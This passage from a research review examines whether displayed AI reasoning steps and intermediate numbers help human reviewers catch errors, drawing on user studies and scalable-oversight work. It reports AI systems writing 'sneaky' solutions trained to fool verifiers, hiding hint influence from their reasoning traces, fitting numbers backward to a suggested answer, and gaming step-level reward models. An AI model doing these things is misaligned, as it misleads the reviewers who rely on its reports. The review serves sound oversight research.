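The comparison between answers alone and answers with summaries is the fairest, because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries did not improve performance, and given the size of the groups, a benefit of more than about a quarter of a question is unlikely. But people who saw the summaries trusted the system more, rating it 3.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.61 for people who saw only the answers.

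The full traces seem to have done harm, but the experiment cannot establish that they were the cause. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose questions on which the two models had the same score, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and one model may have answered these better. Another difference between the groups was the button, which was meant to encourage people to think before they saw the answer. It may not have worked, since few participants mentioned it when describing how they had used the chatbot.

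Participants' descriptions suggest why a full trace might not help. About 35% of the people who saw one relied on the chatbot for the answer and checked little themselves, compared with 28% of those who saw a summary. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one called the responses "so incredibly long". Only about one in five said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which is much closer to what a careful reviewer would do.

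None of the displays helped people judge their own performance. All three groups overestimated their scores, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the number of questions they had answered correctly. A reviewer who has read a trace may therefore think a check was thorough when it was not. Reading also takes time. Participants took 43 minutes on average with answers only, 59 with summaries and 51 with full traces, although those who saw reasoning also had to answer extra questions about it.

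Participants in this test solved problems with an AI system, so their scores reflect their own logical ability as well as their skill at catching its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

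When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than they did when they saw no explanation at all. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that visible reasoning can expose a wrong answer. It is not conclusive, because the researchers used contradictions that the models had produced naturally, and the questions that led to them may have differed from the others in other ways. But it fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A reader can recognize a contradiction without knowing the answer and can look up a fact by following a link to a source, but an explanation that is consistent but wrong offers neither kind of help.

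### Solutions that users could not verify

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose problems that most participants could not solve. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and the participants were high school graduates recruited online. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people took part, including one that saw only the answers.

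| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

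People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but accepted wrong answers just as often. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more of both, and the increase was larger for right answers. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

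People rejected 46% of the wrong answers with or without the full trace, but the trace reduced the share of right answers they rejected from 40% to 25%. A fair comparison requires both groups to reject the same share of right answers. If the people who saw the trace had also rejected 40%, the detection model suggests that they would have caught about 62% of the wrong answers. The trace may therefore have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they used it to accept more right answers rather than to reject more wrong ones.

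People who saw the arguments for and against the answer judged it correctly just as often overall, about 60% of the time, but they were more critical. They caught 53% of the wrong answers and rejected 32% of the right ones. Showing these arguments would suit a reviewer for whom missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check. An AI system could do something similar for a cost estimate by listing the strongest reason to doubt each of its main assumptions.

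These differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind, and the main results have no significance tests. The rise in right answers accepted, from 60% to 75%, is fairly large for this many judgments. The fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be due to chance, although the case for showing both sides depends on that fall.

The participants' ratings suggest that finding a trace confusing is a useful warning, even for someone who cannot check it. When people said the trace had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A clear trace could therefore create false confidence. Confusion may stop being a useful warning if models write more clearly, because their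 wrong answers could then be as easy to follow as their right ones.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether they could solve each problem. Those who said they couldn't judged correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Those who said they knew the answer did worse with the trace, at 64% instead of 80%. These results seem to contradict the experiment with short biographies, in which explanations helped only on questions that people could judge for themselves. But few participants said they knew an answer, so the 64% and 80% figures are unreliable, and 59% is not much better than guessing.

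### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what participants could check and in whether anyone saw the answer alone.

| Study | Could participants check the steps? | Answer-only comparison? | Where was the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, with school arithmetic | No | In one step |
| Lim and colleagues | Yes, for most problems | No | In one step |
| Friedman and colleagues | Yes, by careful reading | No | In the conclusion |
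| Sun and colleagues | Often, from general knowledge | No | In the reasoning |
| Fernandes and colleagues | With considerable effort | Yes | In the model's answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Partly, when they had sources | Yes | In the model's answer |
| Palod and colleagues | Rarely | Yes | In the model's answer |

The studies that compared showing the steps with showing only the answer used steps that were hard to check, so their discouraging results come from tasks in which Fok and Weld would expect reasoning to help least. Participants detected errors at high rates when the steps were easy to check, but everyone in those studies saw the steps, so nobody measured how many errors participants would have caught without them.

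Experiments with altered solutions probably overestimate how well people catch mistakes that a model makes and then carries through its later steps. When researchers change one step of a correct solution, that step usually conflicts with the problem or with the steps around it. A model that makes its own mistake often continues consistently from there. If it starts with a population ten times too large, every later number will follow correctly from the wrong one. A reader who checks only whether the steps agree will find nothing wrong, and needs some outside knowledge of the population to catch the error.

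The experiments also differed in how many errors participants were likely to expect. Students who judge ten solutions, nine of them wrong, soon learn to be suspicious. People who use a chatbot to solve problems may start by assuming that it is right, like the students with the false calculator. In ordinary work, gross errors are presumably much rarer than in any of these studies, so reviewers would have less reason to stay alert.

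Plain text did worst in Zhou and colleagues' arithmetic study and best in Lim and colleagues' six-format study, but the two studies compared different things. In the arithmetic study, plain text meant paragraphs, and the alternatives presented the same reasoning in a clearer layout. In the six-format study, the plain text was already split into numbered steps, and the alternatives contained different reasoning because the model had been given different instructions. A plan, for example, describes each operation before the model carries it out, so participants may have been unsure which of two related steps contained the error. The results are compatible if people do best with a short series of separate steps in which each number is easy to trace, and gain nothing from extra commentary. Neither study compared that combination with showing only an answer.

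### Numbers without a sense of scale

None of these studies tests whether people catch errors of magnitude in a realistic quantitative analysis more often when they see its intermediate values. The school arithmetic problems come closest, but their numbers are mostly arbitrary. If a problem states that a girl has 7 apples and the solution uses 70, a reader can find the mistake by rereading the problem, but 70 apples is not impossible in itself. The detection model assumes that reviewers have a rough expectation for each number, and the arithmetic problems gave students little basis for one. The exam questions involved real physical quantities, but few participants would have known what sizes to expect.

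The test with managers' cost estimates, in which one input is ten times too large, would fill this gap if it included a third group to cover reasoning traces. Some managers would see only the total, some a table of the main values with units, and some the full trace, which contains the same numbers as the table but takes much longer to read. Researchers would also have to recalculate every value that depends on the wrong input, so that the steps stayed consistent. If the table group caught more errors than the trace group at the same rate of false alarms, the problem with traces would be the surrounding text rather than the numbers.

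## Experiments on supervising AI systems step by step

A manager who cannot judge an entire fifty-page forecast may still be able to judge one page or one number. If colleagues judge the other pages, nobody has to understand the whole forecast. AI safety researchers study this approach because they expect AI systems to produce work that no single person can check. Developers can also train the systems on judgments of single steps, which changes the steps that reviewers later see.

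### Judging an argument one piece at a time

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research group Ought argue for judging each step of an AI system's reasoning rather than judging or training the system on its final results. This requires splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, a method Ought calls factored cognition.

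The best argument for supervising steps is that people often need to trust a result before they can observe the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, rather than because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Someone reviewing a twenty-year forecast also has to judge it before the outcome is known. The other argument is that a system trained on measured results may learn to improve the measurement without improving the work.

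Stuhlmüller and Byun also give reasons for doubt. In image recognition and language processing, systems built from understandable parts performed worse than systems trained only on their results. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to train on results in other fields too.

Ought (2020) had already tested the idea on people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly either true or false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. They collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, including some on simpler versions of the arguments.

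With the most favorable settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, this procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. These settings nearly let the most skeptical of about 32 judgments decide each case. The procedure did little better than guessing under a more moderate rule, which passed a step if roughly three-quarters of its judges thought it was probably true. It then rejected 16 of the false claims and 12 of the true ones.

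The experiment also had no group that judged whole arguments, so it cannot show whether judging the parts works better. The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed under the moderate rule, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Each subclaim looked relevant, but together they did not show that the politics were the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history.

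Ought had judges assess the jump as another step, and they still missed the flaw in it. The same could happen with a cost estimate in which every line is right but two lines count the same salaries.

### Dividing a program so that people can repair it

People did much better in an experiment where they could see how the parts fitted together. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave 30 programmers faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Sometimes they saw the original program, and sometimes a version that GPT-4 had divided into named functions with short descriptions. The researchers checked that both versions gave the same outputs on test cases, so dividing the program had not repaired it.

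The less experienced programmers fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63% of the divided ones. Experts repaired 57% and 90%. With the divided programs, less experienced programmers reached the same average test score in 12 minutes instead of 40. Dividing the programs helped a lot on hard problems but very little on easy ones.

One faulty program was written for a problem in which a set of doors affected one another. The divided version had one function for all the doors and another for a single door, which made it clear that the program treated each door separately. Programmers could therefore find the mistake in the plan by reading the outline. In a numerical analysis, a one-line formula that connects the main quantities could help readers find the same kind of mistake.

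Dividing the program by a mechanical rule that gave every loop and condition its own function helped people less than dividing it based on earlier programmers' experience. When people guessed which of two divisions would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Their opinions about the six formats of reasoning were also a poor guide to what helped them.

All the programs in this experiment were faulty, and the programmers' task was to repair them, so the results do not show how often people would notice an error in ordinary use.

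Some work is hard to divide. In Ought's experiment, one reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a whole paragraph of description, with no single sentence that a judge could quote as evidence. Of the 12 true claims rejected under the moderate rule, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small argument. Ought's answer was to build larger arguments with more levels, but going from one level to two had not clearly improved accuracy. The choice of which past years to base a forecast on may not divide as easily as arithmetic does, because it depends on many facts at once.

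### Training a model to score each step

Ought's method requires people to judge every new piece of work. Developers can avoid this by training a second model, called a process reward model, to imitate the judges. The system first writes many solutions in separate steps, and people label each step as right, wrong or neutral. The process reward model learns to predict these labels and can then score the steps of new solutions.

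A common way to combine the scores is to multiply them. For example, if each step of a five-step estimate has a 95% chance of being right, the whole estimate scores 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If four steps score 99% and the fifth scores 10%, the whole estimate scores just under 10%. Averaging those five scores would give 81% and hide the low-scoring step. Developers can use the combined score to choose the best of several solutions, or as a reward in further training.

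The best-known test is by Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who collected about 800,000 labels rating individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many candidates 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The step labels helped the model choose solutions, but the experiment did not test whether people catch more errors when they see the steps.

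Developers soon looked for cheaper labels. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes two replacements for human labelers. One has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The other asks a language model to judge the step, which has produced better training data. The first method can give a high score to a step with a wrong number if the model usually corrects it later, so the score is a poor substitute for checking the number.

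*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models also typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets, and do worse than language models asked to criticize each step in words. Meanwhile, as Stuhlmüller and Byun had feared, developers have returned to supervising outcomes. They now train reasoning traces mainly by rewarding correct final answers, according to Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito's *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

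Rewarding each step can also backfire, because a system may learn to raise its score without doing better work. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step scores kept rising during training while the system's success rate peaked and then fell. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a system trained with one scoring model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly, and a system trained with another put its whole solution into a single long step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that systems may also write long series of steps that add nothing.

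A developer who rewarded an AI system for plausible intermediate quantities could run into the same problems. The system might show fewer quantities, combine several calculations in one line, or add easy numbers that nobody would question.

Fixed rules are harder to game when they test exactly what matters. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes having software, rather than a learned judge, check each step against a declared description of what that step must return. For a cost estimate, the description could require a figure in dollars per year, and software could also recompute the total, but neither check would establish that a salary used in the estimate is realistic.

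### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Another approach rewards the system when a weaker model can tell that its solution is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school word problems by rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they had on solutions from the original model.

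The researchers then alternated between training two models. The smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger one, the prover, was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it and repeated the process.

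The main human test used 75 paid checkers and almost 16,000 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so rejecting everything would have scored only 50%. They could not use calculators or take notes. Over the rounds of training, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged the new model's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the new model solved substantially more problems.

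The model gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained purely on correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the two models solved 60% and 80% of problems, respectively. A reviewer would therefore have found each solution easier to check but had more wrong ones to catch.

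The time limit probably matters, because solutions that work through a problem several times are longer, and checkers might cope with them if they had ten minutes. All the checkers saw written steps, so the study also lacks a comparison with checkers who saw only the answer.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by using two separate models. One solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. On similar word problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. Because the translator writes its steps after the answer is known, a reviewer cannot assume that the solver used them.

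Some ordinary reasoning models may already be hard for weaker checkers to follow. Roytburg and colleagues cut off more than 84,000 reasoning traces at various points and had small models continue from there. Traces from more accurate models tended to help the small models less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate of the 12 models ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the top four for accuracy, ranked first.

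### Solutions written to deceive

The sneaky solutions show what could go wrong if a system learned to satisfy its checkers instead of informing them. OpenAI gives two for the same problem, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round of training, the sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave five times 9 as 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic was right, so redoing it would not expose the error. A reader had to notice that the solution multiplied Aliya's age by five just after stating that Shawna is three times as old.

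In a pilot study, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Still, the two solutions about Shawna's father illustrate a change that would matter to reviewers, since a system trained to pass software that catches arithmetic mistakes can still make mistakes in its inputs.

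### Critiques that tell a reviewer where to look

An AI system can also help by pointing to a suspect step, which saves the reviewer from reading all the others. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found many more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms, an increase that *FindTheFlaws* (2025) puts at about 50%. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people reviewing code wrote more thorough critiques with AI help. They were no more thorough than the AI critic alone, but they reported fewer nonexistent problems.

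People may also be able to judge answers that they could not produce themselves, and a critique may make this easier. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with Chinese university-entrance mathematics. The AI system answered 46% of the questions correctly, and people working alone did worse. People were right 53% of the time when they reviewed the AI system's answers, and 56% when they reviewed its critiques of those answers. These gains are small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 128 answers, in which case the rise from 53% to 56% is a difference of four questions.

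The main danger is that people defer to the critic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead reviewers to accept the AI's view every time, which would defeat the purpose of having reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In a cost estimate, the equivalent would be to show a doubtful salary beside a figure from a published survey and let the reviewer decide.

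People who notice a problem do not always act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Researchers who test intermediate quantities should therefore record both whether reviewers mark a number as odd and whether they reject or correct the analysis.

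### Numbers as steps

Two more of the sneaky solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print involve quantities that people know from daily life. In one, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives 75 logs. The solution claims that he needs 17 trees. He needs 8, but few readers would object to 17. One of the intermediate quantities is the number of days in that period, which the solution gives as 14. Most people would see at once that 14 days is too few for four months.

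The other solution calculates how much paint Tom and Jerry need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 3.25 gallons and rounds up to 4, when the correct figures are 2.875 and 3. At $50 a gallon, each of them would pay $100 instead of $75. No number looks odd, so a sanity check on sizes would miss the mistake, but software that repeats the division would catch it. The small verifier had given both solutions high scores.

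Numbers are easier to check than the claims in Ought's experiment, because software can redo the arithmetic and people can look up many of the inputs. But wrong numbers can look plausible, and training could favor the ones that do. Suppose 100 analyses each have one input that is ten times too large, and another 100 each have one that is twice too large. In the detection model, a checker whose expectations for the inputs are accurate to within a factor of 2 rejects 91 of the first group and 17 of the second. If a developer keeps only the analyses that pass, 9 tenfold errors and 83 twofold errors remain. A human reviewer with the same expectations as the checker would query none of them. A reviewer with equally good but independent expectations would query about 8 of the tenfold errors and 14 of the twofold ones.

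Training a system to pass the checker could have a similar effect, since it would favor wrong numbers that look normal. The reviewer should therefore use information that was not used in training or automatic checking, such as last year's accounts. Developers could also reward correct calculations and have ordinary software display the values, so that the system isn't rewarded for choosing persuasive numbers.

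For a large analysis, an organization could divide the review by what people know. The payroll office could check the headcount and salaries, and the facilities manager could check the rent. Ought's judges knew nothing about the films beyond the quotations they saw, so colleagues with firsthand knowledge might do much better. One person would still have to read the formula and the full list of terms, because someone who sees only the rent cannot tell that the estimate leaves out insurance.

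## Whether the displayed steps are the ones the model used

Suppose an official asks an AI system what missed appointments cost a city's clinics each year. The system first arrives at $4 million, perhaps because the official mentioned that figure, and then writes down factors that multiply to that amount: 400,000 appointments a year, 10% of them missed, at $100 each. The true values are 200,000, 5% and $40, which give $400,000. Each factor is at most 2.5 times too high, but together they make the answer ten times too high.

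In the detection model, a reviewer who knows each number to within a factor of 2 would query at least one of these three about half the time. If the whole error were in one number, the reviewer would query at least one 92% of the time. A typing slip usually affects one number, but a system that fits its numbers to an answer can spread the error across all of them. The system could also have supported $2 million with equally plausible numbers (250,000 appointments, 8% missed, $100 each), so their plausibility is weak evidence for the total.

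Anthropic observed something similar when it traced the internal signals behind an answer from its model Claude. The researchers gave Claude a hard math problem, to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, along with an incorrect hint that the result was 4. Claude worked backward from the hint and gave the cosine as 0.8, because 5 times 0.8 is 4. A cosine can be 0.8, so a reader who checked only its size would have found nothing wrong.

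An answer can follow from the displayed numbers even if they did not cause it, as in the clinic example. Anyone can check whether it follows by redoing the calculation, without knowing what happened inside the model.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) automated this test. One language model wrote out the steps of a solution without results. A second model, which never saw the question, interpreted the steps, and ordinary software did the arithmetic. When the original answer was correct, this procedure recovered it 98.1% of the time for school arithmetic, but only 38.5% for questions that combine facts from several documents. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, presumably because recomputing from wrong steps or inputs gives a wrong answer again.

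### Planting a hint

Researchers need experiments to find out whether the steps caused the answer. One method is to add a hint to a question and check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Their misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them.

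Young tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

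These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The figures are good evidence that traces often leave out an influence on the answer, but they don't show exactly how often this happens.

Models acknowledged the hint least often, in 35.5% of cases, when the hint was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A system revising an estimate might similarly stay close to its previous total and present new factors as a fresh calculation. A reviewer who wants an independent estimate should start a new conversation without mentioning the earlier figure or the expected one.

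Many reviewers read only the finished answer, which mentions hints less often than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the finished answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. Finished answers leave out much of what is in the trace, so these omissions are not necessarily concealment. But someone reviewing a cost estimate still needs to know whether the person who requested it supplied the total.

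*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests overstate how unfaithful traces are, and that traces can be reliable when researchers evaluate them with more suitable tools. This seems at least partly right. A trace can omit one influence and still record calculations that affected the answer. A model can also adopt a hinted option in a multiple-choice test without doing any work, but it is harder to skip the work when producing a budget from a company's records.

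### Changing a step

Researchers can also alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces short and inserted mistakes into them. According to Young, they found that answers depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes an experiment from the same year in which Gao added between −3 and +3 to an intermediate number in the working of an arithmetic problem. Some GPT models still gave the correct answer.

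Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step by making small random changes to its numbers and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, since a step may matter only when the others are unreliable, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. For example, if altering a step lowers confidence from 90% to 88% with the earlier steps intact and from 30% to 20% with them altered, the score is (0.02 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.06.

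On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these were intermediate calculations.

A model may use its displayed calculations even if it ignores a slightly altered number in them. It may be able to work out the right number from the question, much as a person might correct a slip in their own notes. But a reviewer who finds a wrong subtotal in a trace cannot assume that the final answer contains the same mistake, and can find out only by redoing the remaining steps.

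### Answers that come before the steps

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a model settles on its answer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer from the model's internal signals partway through a trace. They also asked another language model to identify the answer from the text written so far.

On general-knowledge questions, the probes predicted the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with high accuracy from the start, well before the text revealed them. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the model reading the text, but for GPT-OSS the two rates matched less closely. The models therefore seem to rely more on the displayed steps when the question is hard.

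Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used signals from before the reasoning began to predict whether a model would justify a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Estimating a country's total car sales may be like answering a general-knowledge question, because the model could have seen the total during training. Estimating a cost for one firm is probably more like answering the science questions, unless the user suggests a figure.

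Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, offer some reassurance that models rarely settle on a wrong answer at the start. They had small Qwen models solve math problems, then had each model finish its solution 50 times from every step. The share of these attempts that reached the original answer measures how settled that answer was at that step. Among wrong solutions, the model was already likely to reach its wrong answer from the first step onward in only 1–3% of cases, or 12.4% for a model using a long reasoning trace. The problems contained no hints, so these figures may not apply when a user supplies an expected total.

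### Steps that look important and steps that are

Du and colleagues also used these repeated attempts to measure how important each step was. They counted a step as important if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the main set of solutions did. In one example, two similar sentences each suggested that there might be a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, increased the chance from about 52% to 94%.

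The researchers then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps from the text. They did not test people. The best model not trained for the task did better than chance, but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, especially on wrong solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55–60% of those in wrong solutions were important, but only 8–16% of those in correct solutions.

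A reviewer still cannot ignore the other 98% of steps. If a model would always multiply by the same population at a given step, writing that step does not change the chance of reaching its answer. The step's measured importance is therefore zero, but a wrong population would still make the answer wrong. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary yet have no importance by their measure. Reviewers should choose what to check by how much each number affects the calculation, which they can work out from the formula.

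### Correct traces and correct answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines whether correct traces go with correct answers. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about a supplied text. Each trace named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact, so both steps could be checked automatically. The trace and the answer were both correct on only 28% of test problems. The other 72% include problems with wrong traces, so the figure does not show how often a correct trace ended in a wrong answer.

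A model can also give a correct answer with an incorrect trace. On one set of reading puzzles, a model answered about 94% of the questions correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a correct trace on only 23%. On roughly 72% of the questions, the answer was correct but the trace contained a mistake, so a reader who checked the trace might have rejected a correct answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong traces paired with right answers. On questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B then answered 64% correctly, compared with 53% after training on correct traces. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly better with correct traces (82% against 79%). Because the training taught these models to give answers that did not match their steps, the results show only that a mismatch is possible. They do not measure how common it is in commercial systems, and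 none of the questions tested a numerical analysis.

In another part of the study, the researchers trained models on four kinds of trace and had 100 people rate the traces, 25 people for each kind. Most of the models answered most accurately when trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, but people rated those traces least interpretable, at about 3.4 out of 5. Short traces built by fixed rules scored between 4.6 and 4.9 but produced less accurate models. The researchers conclude that developers should design explanations for users separately from the traces that help a model perform well.

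### Taking the numbers from the calculation itself

Such an explanation could have the same problem if a model writes it after reaching the answer. For calculations, a better option is for the AI system to write a formula or a short program that ordinary software runs. The display takes every number directly from that run, so the numbers shown are the ones that produced the result, whatever happened inside the model beforehand. In the clinic example, the program would store 400,000, 10% and $100, multiply them, and display the stored values beside the total.

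Young describes an early version of this approach, proposed by Lyu and colleagues in 2023. Their system translated a question into symbolic steps, such as Python code, and then ran those steps to get the answer. Young notes that the approach does not work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into code.

Running the calculation ensures that the arithmetic is correct and lets a reviewer see the effect of a correction. If the reviewer changes the cost of a missed appointment from $100 to $40, the total falls from $4 million to $1.6 million. A model that rewrites its explanation in prose might instead increase another factor and still report a total near $4 million. But the guarantee covers only numbers that software copies from the run. If the model retypes them in a summary, it can make a mistake or report figures from an earlier run.

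The model still chooses the inputs. If it has already arrived at $4 million, it can write a program with inputs that give that total, or try several versions and present the one that matches. It can even enter the total as a fixed value and display the factors beside it. Developers can make this harder by having the program read its inputs from named records and by logging every run. In the clinic example, the booking system would have supplied the correct figure of 200,000 appointments.

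When no records exist, the system could estimate each factor in a separate conversation that contains neither the total nor the user's guess, so that it has no target to fit the factors to. Young cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting a question into subquestions before answering made the reasoning more faithful, though this doesn't show that the separate estimates would be accurate.

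The choice of method also still needs to be checked. If the clinics fill most missed appointments with walk-in patients, a program that multiplies the number of missed appointments by the full cost of each will overstate the loss, even if it runs without error.

### Judging an argument on its merits

It may not matter how a model arrived at its answer if the argument it gives is sound. Mathematicians often guess a theorem before they prove it, and readers can check the proof without knowing how its author found it. Fok and Weld take a similar view of explanations for single decisions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating traces as sufficient explanations without further verification, but still recommends that people keep using them to communicate.

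Reviewing an argument this way can expose bad reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a separate conversation, reviewed 69 of its own solutions that may have reached their answers through clearly illogical steps. It flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed an error. It also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a person would still have had to sort through many false alarms.

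Judging an argument on its merits makes the most sense when the reviewer can check every input against a source. If the clinics' records had confirmed all three factors, $4 million would have been a reasonable estimate even if the model had guessed it first. But if the reviewer can judge only whether each factor seems reasonable, the steps don't establish the total the way valid steps prove a theorem. Many sets of reasonable factors give different totals, and the model may have picked the set that matched its guess.

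A reviewer in that position has another reason to write down values before opening the analysis. The reviewer can multiply those values and compare the product with the AI system's total. In the detection model, this comparison catches the tenfold error in the clinic example about as often as checking the three displayed factors does, but it raises false alarms on 5% of sound analyses instead of 14%.

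## Tools that show the numbers inside AI-made spreadsheets and data analyses

Since 2023, researchers have built tools that show the steps of an AI-made calculation to the person who has to check it. They have tested these tools mostly in single sessions of one to two hours, with roughly 12 to 24 participants.

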